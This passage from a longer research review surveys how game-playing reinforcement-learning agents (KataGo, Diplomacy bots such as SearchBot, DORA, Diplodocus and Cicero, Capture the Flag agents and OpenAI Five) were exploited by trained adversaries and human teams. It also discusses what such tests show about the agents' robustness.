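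At one stage of training, the left-side main agent beat almost all the right-side agents in the league, including the exploiter trained to beat it. Its performance against the league's exploiters was a poor guide to how it would do against a new one, because it had already trained against their strategies.

This result may not apply directly to AlphaStar. The Street Fighter experiments ran on a single server, with far fewer agents than AlphaStar's league. The agents were also not especially strong, since the game's built-in opponent had a higher rating than most of them, including the league agent on the right side. A larger league with longer training might have left fewer weaknesses. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent trained against exploiters still needs to be tested against new ones.

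### Similar results, different weaknesses

As in poker, two agents can play each other almost evenly and still differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit. Rubin's *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied this in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game for AI competitions in which players can't see each other's hands. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chose each move with a neural network, without search. Rubin built a rival by training a network to imitate the competition's runner-up and adding search. The rival guesses many possible versions of the hidden cards and picks the plan for the whole turn that does best on average across them.

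This type of search has known theoretical flaws. It plans as though each guess were true, but a real player has to choose one plan without knowing which guess is right. Rubin therefore wanted to know whether the search had made the agent stronger but easier to exploit.

The new agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL under official time limits, with both players using the same deck. Without search, it won 26.8%. Rubin then repeated an attack that Haluška and Schmid had developed against ByteRL. The attack fine-tunes a trained policy for 250 rounds against a frozen opponent, using a fixed set of 32 decks.

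After training, the attacker won 90.1% of games against ByteRL. Against the new agent, it won 61.9% when the agent considered 16 guesses about the hidden cards and 69.3% when it considered 64. A version of the new agent had won only 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so games between the two would not have revealed that ByteRL was much easier to exploit.

The comparison is imperfect because the agent's setup differed between the two tests. The 50.5% result came from a version that considered 64 guesses and knew nothing about ByteRL's deck. In the attack, the agent considered 16 guesses and knew the attacker's exact deck. Rubin didn't test how well the agent would resist an attack if it had the larger search budget it used under competition conditions. Even so, both versions did much better than ByteRL against the same method of attack.

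The same attack may test some agents harder than others. At 4,096 visits, one adversary won 4% of games against the final program of the nine-round KataGo defence, while another won 59%.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found the same problem in a different kind of attack, which slightly distorts what a simulated robot observes. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often worked badly against another, so they trained 2,328 attackers per agent, whereas earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. The comparison between ByteRL and its rival would be more convincing if Rubin had varied the attacker's settings in the same way.

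### Missing coverage without a coalition

These adversaries all played alone and made only legal moves, so they won without a joint plan like Ann and Ben's in the coin game. Every two-player zero-sum game has an unexploitable policy, but KataGo and the Street Fighter agents had not learned one, and a single opponent could find the weaknesses that remained after training.

Finding such a weakness can be difficult even for a large group of people. Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their attacks. Training the ring adversary took about a million games, after which an expert could learn its plan from game records. A group therefore doesn't need many skilled players to discover an exploit like this, because one member with enough computing power can train an adversary against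 a downloadable copy of the program and teach the others its plan.

Training has more situations to cover in a game with more opponents. If each opponent has 200 legal moves, the agent faces 200 possible moves per turn against one opponent and 40,000 possible combinations against two who move at the same time.

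## Experiments in Diplomacy and other games that mix cooperation with competition

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. All seven move at the same time, and a single player often has more than 10^20 legal combinations of orders in one turn (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). Because players can hardly win alone, alliances matter far more than in Go or poker. Since 2020, researchers have built several agents that play Diplomacy as well as strong humans. But their experiments never set an agent against people who had agreed to act together, and several features of their design made such agreements unlikely.

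### How the game works

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players with more centres can build more units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each player starts with three or four units. Every turn, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's.

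All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so fights usually depend on support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich. With one unit on each side, neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles on the same turn, that support no longer counts and both moves fail, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

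Most AI research uses "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their orders. A winner scores 100%. If the game ends in a draw, a common system divides the score according to the square of each player's number of centres, C:

score of player i = Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ²

Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

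### SearchBot against people

Gray and colleagues built an agent called SearchBot. It starts from a neural network, the blueprint, that learned to imitate the players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot considers the orders the blueprint rates most likely for each player. It calculates an approximate equilibrium among these orders, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint from the next turn on, and plays its part of that equilibrium.

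SearchBot played 116 anonymous no-press games on the website webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it ranked 17th among 901 players. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57. Its average ranged from 14.6% as Turkey to 38.0% as England, but it played each country fewer than 20 times, so luck could explain much of the difference. Over the three months of play, the researchers fixed bugs and updated the model, so the 26.6% combines results from several versions of SearchBot.

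Because people might adapt to SearchBot over time, Gray and colleagues also looked for ways to exploit it. They trained an exploiter to play alone against six copies of a frozen agent. It averaged at least 54% against the blueprint. SearchBot needs at least a minute to choose its orders, so training against it would have taken too long. The researchers instead trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot, and an exploiter averaged at least 42% against the imitation.

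The 42% figure is a lower bound for the imitation, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound for SearchBot. The imitation is the weaker player, and Gray and colleagues expect the same training to achieve less against SearchBot, but they couldn't measure how much less.

They also invited two experts, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. Between them, the experts played 35 games against each of three bots, five as each country. As in the other tests, one human faced six copies of the same bot. The oldest of the three, DipNet, also imitated human players.

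| Six copies of | Experts' average score | Trained exploiter's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | not tested |
| Blueprint | 22.5% | at least 54% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | at least 42% (against the imitation) |

Thirty-five games is a small sample. The experts scored points against SearchBot only in their five games as France, where they averaged 40%, the equivalent of two wins. If each game were all or nothing, a player with a true average of 14.3% would win two or fewer of 35 games about 11% of the time. The experts may therefore have been about as good as SearchBot in this setting, but were probably not much better.

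The order of play probably strengthens the result. With each country, the experts played DipNet first, then the blueprint and finally SearchBot, so they had the most practice by the time they played it. But habits that worked against the first two bots could have misled them against the third. SearchBot also used its faster settings in these games, taking about two minutes a turn instead of the 20 it usually took in slower online games.

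A bigger problem is that the experts missed most of a weakness that the researchers knew about. The trained exploiter scored about 40 points above average against the blueprint, while the experts gained only about 8, a fifth as much, against the same network at the same settings. Their failure against SearchBot is therefore weak evidence of what a longer search for weaknesses would have found. The paper's abstract says that SearchBot "is unexploitable by expert humans", but the evidence is only that two experts failed to exploit it in 35 games.

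### One exploiter against six copies

In all of these tests, one exploiter played against six copies of the agent, so none of them tested a single agent against a coordinated group of people.

Testing one player against six copies of an agent shows whether a lone newcomer can do well in a population of identical agents. Anthony and colleagues compare this to asking whether a new type of animal can invade an established population. The test doesn't show how one agent would do if two of its neighbours agreed to attack it. The six copies also share a policy, so they tend to have compatible expectations about who will support whom, even though they can't send messages. A single agent playing among people lacks that advantage.

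Anthony and colleagues warned that one of their tests could make an agent look safer than it is. The test gave an exploiter only a few samples of what six copies of the agent might do. The copies could pass without being good at Diplomacy if they all played moves fixed in advance and united against anyone who did something else. The same plan could defeat a fully trained exploiter if the six copies were strong enough together. But if one such agent played with six people, all six would depart from its script, and it would attack them all without allies.

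Training made their own agents harder to exploit from a few samples, but the strongest exploiters still reached 48%, and that figure changed little as training went on.

If all six other players agree to eliminate an agent, they start with 18 or 19 units against its three or four. Almost certainly no policy could survive that, so a test with six attackers would be a poor measure of the agent's quality. A test with two or three attackers would be more informative and could use the measure of harm from the section on game theory, which compares the agent's normal score with its score against the group's most damaging plan.

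The ban on messages makes even a two-player attack harder to arrange. Suppose France and Italy each have one unit beside the same three German provinces, and a single unsupported German unit holds each province. To dislodge a defender, one attacker must move and the other must support that exact move. If France and Italy each choose a province and a role at random, they pick the same province a third of the time and different roles half the time, so the attack works one time in six. If they can agree on a plan, it always works. Experienced players can do better than chance by reading each other's earlier orders, but they still have to guess.

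People on webDiplomacy also could not easily compare notes on SearchBot or single it out, because they did not know which player it was and it used several accounts. It averaged 26.6% against people who mostly treated it as another person.

Gray and colleagues noticed one weakness that a group might use. When one player is about to win and the others must cooperate to prevent it, SearchBot sometimes keeps attacking the players it should be helping. One cause is that it considers only a sample of the possible orders, and in some positions they found that none of the sampled orders could prevent the loss. This happens more often late in the game, when players have more units and many more possible orders. A leading player with one accomplice might be able to keep SearchBot fighting someone other than the leader.

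### Self-play and incompatible conventions

In a 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues presented DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. They first trained it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and invited that version's top players to face it. The players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the games that counted. DORA still scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

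The researchers then trained an exploiter to beat a frozen copy of DORA, starting from DORA's own networks. It won 90.5% of its games, and 85.8% when DORA could search for additional orders during play. Gray and colleagues had attacked an imitation of their agent, but these researchers had made training fast enough to attack the agent itself. As with KataGo, a trained adversary easily beat a program that strong human players could not beat.

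In the seven-player game, the results depended heavily on who filled the other six seats.

| Lone player | Other six players | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | Copies of DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA from a second training run | Copies of the first DORA | 3.2% |
| First DORA | Copies of the second DORA | 7.5% |
| DORA | Copies of SearchBot | 11.0% |

DORA did not score well above 14.3% at a table of SearchBots, as it should have if it were simply a much better player. Bakhtin and colleagues think the agents had learned incompatible conventions. A support order must exactly match the order it supports, so two players who would attack different provinces in the same position waste each other's help. Each convention works well when everyone follows it. Even a second DORA, trained by the same method from a different random start, did badly among copies of the first.

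These results support the criticism of one-against-six tests. None of the outsiders in the table had trained to exploit DORA, but their scores show that a lone player can do very badly against six copies just by not fitting in with them. Such scores would make DORA look exceptionally secure, but in a later tournament, where one DORA at a time played with six people, it averaged only 13% and ranked 32nd of 43.

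### Staying close to human play

That tournament comes from Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They wanted an agent that learned from self-play without drifting away from human conventions. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as if each player were trying to maximise

uᵢ(π) − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, πᵢ is the player's policy, and τᵢ is a policy that imitates people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as πᵢ favours orders that people rarely give. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, so the larger it is, the more closely a player imitates a typical human and the less it pursues a higher score. Diplodocus models the other players as having any of several values of λ but chooses its own orders with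 a low one. It therefore predicts roughly human behaviour from the others while playing somewhat better than the people it imitates.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants, human or AI, who had played at least five games. BRBot, an agent trained to beat an imitation of human players, averaged 23%, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that Diplodocus was stronger.

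The participants knew that each game included an AI but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour instead of by results, to reduce the temptation to collude. According to the paper's appendix, anonymity was partly meant to stop people from collectively eliminating the agent, because targeting it is "a simple way to break the symmetry". At the start of a game, a player has little reason to attack one neighbour rather than another. If everyone knows which player is the AI, they have an obvious common target that they can choose without sending a message.

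Imitating people may also leave an agent unprepared for such an attack. The imitation policy comes from ordinary online games, in which players had no known bot to unite against. If its neighbours could identify Diplodocus, it would probably underestimate how likely they were to attack it together. The tournament could not test this, because its participants couldn't identify the agent.

Three Diplomacy experts later reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which agent had played in which game. They disagreed about a lot, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. But some of their comments suggest how allies might exploit an agent they had studied. One expert thought that what made Diplodocus-Low change alliances was predictable. Another noticed that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it, and often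 tried to side with a player who was attacking it. If two players knew this, one could accept the agent's help while both prepared to attack it.

### What happens when people can talk

Cicero, an agent from Meta, plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it combines a language model with planning and infers other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

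Cicero's opponents could arrange joint attacks by message, which removed one of the obstacles that protected SearchBot and Diplodocus. The other obstacle remained, because the opponents apparently didn't know they were playing against an AI. Gizmodo reported that the researchers found no in-game messages suggesting that anyone thought so. People may well have formed alliances against Cicero, as they do against anyone in Diplomacy, but apparently not because it was an AI, and not with any knowledge of its particular weaknesses. Its results are good evidence that it could handle ordinary alliances among people who thought it was human.

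When an agent played among several people in these experiments, they didn't know which player it was. The people who did know which opponents were bots had no other humans to ally with. Moore and Fried each faced six copies of a bot, and the people in the France-against-Austria games played one-on-one against DORA. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would have turned against an AI they recognised, and none tested a coalition formed against the AI.

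The organisers of the 2022 tournament could have tested this by telling the players in half of the games which of them was the AI. Judging by the variation in Diplodocus's scores, about 130 games of each kind would be enough to detect a fall in its average score from 27% to 20%, with a gap of two standard errors. Detecting the effect of a planned attack by two chosen neighbours might take fewer games, because the effect would probably be larger.

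### Adversaries that only sabotage

Training adversaries instead of recruiting people causes a different problem in games that involve cooperation. When two players share a score, an adversary can hurt its partner just by not cooperating. In Go, an adversary has to win to hurt its target, so it must play well in at least some respects.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In the kitchen game Overcooked, for example, agents trained to score badly with unfamiliar partners learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser, so nobody could finish a dish. People might do this to a real system if they were willing to accept the loss. But it reveals almost nothing about the agent being tested, because no partner could score well with someone who blocks the plates.

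A small game with the same structure as one in the paper shows what a better adversary would do. Two players each choose left or right. They get 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't. The adversary can also quit, in which case both players lose 1. If the agent under test always chooses left, an adversary whose only goal is to lower the agent's score will quit, as it would against any other agent.

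Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could have. Quitting fails this requirement because choosing left or right is always better. Choosing right meets it because it is the best response to a partner who also chooses right. So the adversary chooses right, the agent scores 0, and the developer learns that the agent does badly with a partner who chooses the other side. An agent that chose each side half the time would average 0.5 with any partner that meets the requirement.

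In larger games, nobody can check directly whether such a partner exists. Rational policy gradient, the method Lauffer and colleagues propose, gives each adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator in its own copy of the game and learns only to raise its own score there.
2. After one or more trial learning steps, the adversary plays with the agent under test.
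3. The algorithm works out how a small change to the manipulator would have changed what the adversary learned, and adjusts the manipulator so that the agent under test will score lower.
4. The adversary takes a real learning step with the adjusted manipulator, and the process repeats.

The adversary has no reason to sabotage the game. It learns to cooperate well with the manipulator, whose habits are incompatible with those of the agent under test. The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with that agent. Without these games, the manipulator could lower the score just by leaving the adversary unprepared for unfamiliar situations.

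In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversary trained by this method. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise round the kitchen. The adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, which works just as well if both cooks do it. When the two met, each waited for the other to move out of the way.

The researchers also compared agents in a version of a game in which two players collect red or green coins and score when their colours match. The players couldn't see each other's positions. The table's last column gives results for a second kind of rational adversary, which looks for behaviour that the tested agent handles badly but another agent handles well.

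| Agent's training method | Score at end of training | With ordinary adversary | With rational adversary | With comparison-based rational adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Practice with rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Practice with comparison-based rational adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary adversary collected no coins, so every agent scored zero against it. The two rational adversaries revealed differences between the agents, but their results sometimes conflicted. The self-play agent lost almost nothing to one of them and most of its score to the other. A tester who used only the first would have concluded that self-play produced the most robust of the three agents, when it produced the least robust.

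Sabotage can also mislead researchers who want a varied set of partners for training. They often train agents to score well with their own partners and badly with one another, on the theory that such agents must have found different strategies. In the same Overcooked kitchen, an earlier method produced agents that scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with each other. Agents trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 in both cases. The kitchen allowed little variation in strategy, and the earlier agents had scored badly together because they blocked each other.

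Lauffer and colleagues' definition covers any number of players, but their experiments in Overcooked, the coin game and a simplified version of the card game Hanabi all had two players, so they didn't test several adversaries against one agent. The approach might suit Diplomacy, where attacking the agent would often make sense for an adversary as part of an alliance with a third player. A developer would still need another method for attackers whose motives lie outside the game, since the approach is designed to exclude behaviour that makes no sense within it.

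### Attacks by bystanders

An attacker doesn't have to take part in the agent's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents that were neither allies nor opponents of their targets and could influence them only through their shared surroundings. One motive the paper suggests is commercial. A company that wanted a rival's self-driving cars to crash could put its own cars on the same road, without hacking anything.

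The neutral agents couldn't see the score of the agents they were trained to harm, and they saw only part of the map. The researchers therefore rewarded them for visible signs of failure, such as damage to the target or delay in its task, and trained another network to estimate this reward from what the neutral agents could observe. The other agents kept fixed policies while the neutral ones learned.

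Peng and colleagues tested the method in small StarCraft II battles and in a driving simulator.

| Target's task | Success rate without attack | Success rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squad of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
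| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Some of the fall may come from the presence of extra units, whatever they do. In related experiments, Peng and colleagues found that a cooperative team could fail much more often if just one member acted at random. Comparing trained bystanders with randomly moving ones would show how much the learned policy contributes to the fall.

The researchers trained several attackers jointly to pursue the same goal, and together they usually did more damage than one attacker. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to testing a coalition against a fixed agent, although the coalition consisted of programs and the targets were much simpler than a Diplomacy agent. Coalition exploitability would not reflect this damage, because the bystanders gain nothing within the task when the target fails.

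Retraining the targets helped them against a known attack but damaged their normal performance. In one StarCraft battle with three fixed attackers, retraining raised the targets' success rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, an existing defence designed for two-player contests, did better in the one-against-one battle, with success rates of 82% under attack and 98% without. When the researchers changed the density of attackers and retrained them against the defended agent, the agent's success rate under attack fell to 38%.

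## Human teams against fixed agents in Capture the Flag and Dota 2

In two team video games, Capture the Flag and Dota 2, DeepMind and OpenAI let groups of people plan together against opponents they knew were agents. No group in the Diplomacy experiments had that chance. In both video games, a few people learned to win repeatedly by avoiding the direct fights at which the agents excelled.

Each game has only two sides, so players could not form alliances like those in Diplomacy. Teammates could still coordinate during a game and learn about the agents between games.

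### Two testers on one map

In Capture the Flag, each team has a base with a flag. Players capture the enemy flag by touching it and carrying it back to their own flag, which must be at their base. They can also tag opponents, who drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019) describes 30 agents trained together on a version of Capture the Flag built from the shooter Quake III Arena. The agents saw the game from a player's viewpoint, at low resolution, and trained for about 450,000 games of two against two. The map's layout varied at random between games, so agents couldn't rely on memorised routes.

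The matchmaking program favoured opponents with similar Elo ratings. By its formula, it was about 90 times as likely to pick an agent with an even chance of winning as one that was certain to win or lose. As a result, games were close, and an agent that was weak overall but good at beating one particular rival would seldom have met that rival.

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in a tournament, in five groups of eight. Each person played seven games in teams drawn at random from the people and agents, on maps new to everyone. They didn't know which players were agents and weren't allowed to communicate. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only about 5% of the time.

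To find out whether practice and teamwork would help, Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to play against a fixed pair of agents. The testers could talk freely and played on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had not seen in training. In exploratory games, they studied the agents' preferred routes and drew maps. They then communicated precisely to carry the flag along other routes. After six hours, they were winning consistently.

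By taking routes that avoided the agents, people also cancelled two of the agents' main advantages, speed and accuracy in tagging. On average, agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing them, while people took 559. The agents hit with 80% of their attempts and people with 48%.

When the map changed every game, the same testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. These percentages match 4 wins, 1 draw and 11 losses in 16 games. If the testers played only 16 games, their true win rate could plausibly be from 10% to 49%.

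The same testers played the same type of agent in both tests and were equally free to talk. The tests differed in whether the testers could use what they had learned about a map in the next game. They played the single map first, so they had more experience of the agents when they reached the new maps, yet they did worse there. Communication and general familiarity with the agents were therefore not enough for consistent wins.

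It isn't clear how much the testers gained from knowing the agents' habits and how much from knowing the map. The agents carried no memory from one game to the next, so each game they had to explore a complicated maze that the testers had already mapped. A test could keep the same map but use agents from another training run that preferred different routes. If the testers still won without new practice, their knowledge of the map would probably explain most of their success.

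Testing with one pair of people on one map can show that a weakness exists there, but not how many other maps allow a similar plan, how long ordinary players would need to find one, or whether a larger group would have found a plan that worked everywhere. Like a trained exploiter's score, the 25% on new maps is only a lower bound on what better-prepared opponents could achieve. A larger group might, for instance, have better exploited the agents' weakness at long range. Only 0.5% of the agents' successful tags were from more than five map units away, compared with 17% of people's.

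The study also doesn't show how much communication contributed, because the testers could talk in both tests. Tournament players couldn't talk and did much worse, but they also had less practice and kept changing teammates.

### The one-on-one Dota bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and earns gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and towers guard each lane. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march along the lanes and attack whatever they meet. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base.

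OpenAI began with a simpler form of Dota 2, in which two heroes face each other in a single lane and a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how OpenAI's bot, which had learned mainly by self-play, beat several of the world's best players in August 2017. It won 10–0 against one professional and 6–0 against Sumail, a top one-on-one player, who called it unbeatable.

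A few days earlier, another professional, Pajkatt, had beaten the bot in one of three games by buying an unusual item, a magic wand, early on. He lured the bot into a fight, then healed with the wand and other items. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against someone with an early wand. OpenAI had trained it with a few dozen sets of items, which didn't include Pajkatt's. The company added his set and continued training.

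OpenAI then set up the bot at an event where people played over 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means possible. They found three kinds of trick:

- Pulling creeps. A player got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared. After several waves, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map instead of defending the lane, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Buying speed. Two cheap items made the player's hero faster than the bot's at the start, which allowed an early kill. The player then had to use this lead to get one more.
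- Landing early spells. Several very strong players killed the bot at the start by hitting it with three to five spells in quick succession.

OpenAI noted that the third trick took a lot of skill, which suggests that the other two were easier to copy. The professionals had mostly played short series, while visitors to the event played far more games in total and had no reason to play conventionally.

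OpenAI thought it could counter each trick the same way as the wand problem, by adding the situation to training. It expected this approach to fail for the five-player game, where an agent would have to handle strange situations it had never seen.

### How OpenAI Five prepared for unfamiliar play

OpenAI therefore added variety to the training of its five-player program, OpenAI Five, which played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself. According to Berner and colleagues, these games were meant to prevent strategy collapse, in which an agent that needs only a narrow set of tactics to beat its latest opponent forgets how to handle others.

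The program chose among N past versions by giving each one a score q. It picked version i with probability pᵢ, proportional to e^(qᵢ), and lowered the score only when the current agent won:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how seldom some versions play. If the current agent beats version i in a fraction wᵢ of their games, qᵢ falls by an average of 0.01 × wᵢ / N per game against any past version, however often version i appears. The agent therefore gradually stopped meeting versions it always beat and kept meeting those that still won some games. But every opponent was a version of OpenAI Five, so the method could only bring back strategies the program had already used.

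OpenAI also varied the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought. The items varied only around a standard set that the developers had chosen by hand for each hero. Berner and colleagues point out that a team with randomly chosen items is likely to play worse than one with the standard sets. OpenAI Five therefore practised against unusual purchases, but few of them would have been part of a sensible plan. A human team, by contrast, can choose the items for all five heroes to suit a single strategy.

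At one stage, the agents tended to move along one lane as a group of five and fight anyone they met. The developers responded by assigning heroes to random lanes during training and penalising them for leaving. In a later experiment on early training, this made little difference.

### Matches against professional teams

Berner and colleagues list OpenAI Five's major matches against strong human teams. Those from August 2018 onwards were:

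| Date | Opponent | Games OpenAI Five won | Games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team of game commentators | 2 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Chinese Legends | 0 | 1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

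The loss to the commentators was a special case, because OpenAI had let the audience choose the bots' heroes and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, so the developers could see this weakness in advance. KataGo's estimates, by contrast, gave almost no warning before it lost a ring of stones.

Most of OpenAI Five's losses came in long games. The five losses in the table averaged 44 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for its last 12 wins. In its early play, the program sought large fights from the start and had no good way to recover if it fell behind. With longer training, it learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was losing, and it won two games of about 48 minutes against Team Lithium.

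The match against OG, the world champions, was a poor test of whether OpenAI Five still had the weakness, because OG never put it far behind and lost the second game in 21 minutes. In a forum thread about the match, gwern asked whether the program had learned to play long games or had become too strong early on for OG to reach that stage. Gwern thought it would be much better evidence of the program's strength if the whole Dota community, coordinating its attempts, couldn't force it into a long game or find a trick. On a personal blog, Irpan (2019) expected somebody to "figure out a cheese strategy that the bot has trouble handling" ("cheese" is players' slang for a gimmicky tactic).

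### Four days against the public

OpenAI Five Arena gave the public access to OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and that OpenAI Five lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams.

OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 wins from games that people abandoned. Without them, its record was 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%, and people's win rate was 1.02% instead of 0.58%. But leaving these games out overstates how well people did, because they often quit when they were losing, sometimes right after the two teams had chosen their heroes. People's win rate was probably between 0.58% and 1.02%.

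Players used online forums throughout the event to share what they had learned, while the program stayed the same. Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) quotes one player as saying, "They [the bots] are not learning, but we humans are."

If sharing had helped most teams, people's win rate should have climbed over the four days. GamesBeat reported that the first human win took 459 games. WIN.gg counted three winning teams after 1,000 games, and Sputnik gave a record of 1,923 wins and 9 losses, with each loss to a different team. Combining these reports with the final totals gives a rough timeline:

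| Games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% |
| Next 932 | 6 | 0.64% |
| Remaining 5,325 | 33 | 0.62% |

The human win rate seems to have doubled after the first 1,000 games, but this may have been luck. If people had won at the same average rate throughout, there would still have been about a 17% chance of three or fewer wins in the first 1,000 games. There is no sign of a further increase. One team won ten games in the last period, and without that team the rate would have been about 0.4%.

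Changes in the mix of players may have hidden some learning. If professional teams tried the Arena early and less skilled teams came later, the human win rate could have stayed flat even though both groups were improving. The timeline is still evidence that the forums did not give most players a reliable way to win.

### Ten wins in a row

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team had ten of the 42 human wins. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once.

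The team probably won ten games in a row because its plan was particularly good against OpenAI Five. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if all 29 winning teams had played ten games each, with an even chance in every game, the probability that any of them won all ten would be only about 3%. The team was probably not just better at ordinary Dota either, since OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions a few days earlier and had won 12 games in a row against professional teams.

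ONE Esports calls the plan split-pushing. Players avoid group fights and attack buildings in a lane that the enemy has left open, then leave before the defenders arrive. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, and five heroes who stay together can defend only one place at a time. If they turn back to protect a building, the attackers can move to another lane.

The bots could have responded by attacking the human base while its defenders were away. The team prevented this by killing the bots' creeps before they reached the base, a tactic called cutting creeps. Buildings in Dota 2 have backdoor protection, which makes them much harder to damage unless creeps are attacking with the heroes. Without their creeps, the bots couldn't break through this protection, so they had trouble winning the game despite their strength in fights.

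The human players also used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and then run away. They bought items that did extra damage to buildings, so once they had exposed the Ancient, they could destroy it quickly. The bots were slow to come back and defend it. It's hard to tell from this description which parts of the plan were essential.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the human wins in similar terms. In remarks that Sputnik quoted from the website Motherboard, he said that winning teams used every weakness they could find, built up their resources gradually and, above all, would "never engage Five in a fair fight". The two testers in Capture the Flag had also succeeded by avoiding the encounters in which the agents were stronger.

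Split-pushing was already a familiar tactic. In the thread gwern had started before the Arena, one commenter called it the usual counter to a team that attacks as a group. The commenter thought it wouldn't be available because OpenAI Five's games allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes, excluding those best suited to it. The ten-win team therefore had to make a known tactic work with less suitable heroes.

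Self-play may have given OpenAI Five little practice against this plan, because both sides in a training game tended to fight in groups. It also trained without human games, so it had no examples of a tactic that experienced players knew well.

### Weaknesses that training could not repair

Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses came from hand-written rules rather than from how its opponents played in training. These rules decided which items it bought and controlled the courier that delivered them. ONE Esports quotes Brockman as saying that scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he thought the program could still learn to handle invisibility.

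Other weaknesses came from missing information. In a Reddit thread where OpenAI's Dota team answered questions during the Arena, one player pointed out that the bots couldn't see the area covered by Shrapnel, a damaging spell. They walked into it, lost health and only then walked out. A team member agreed that the program lacked some of the information available to people.

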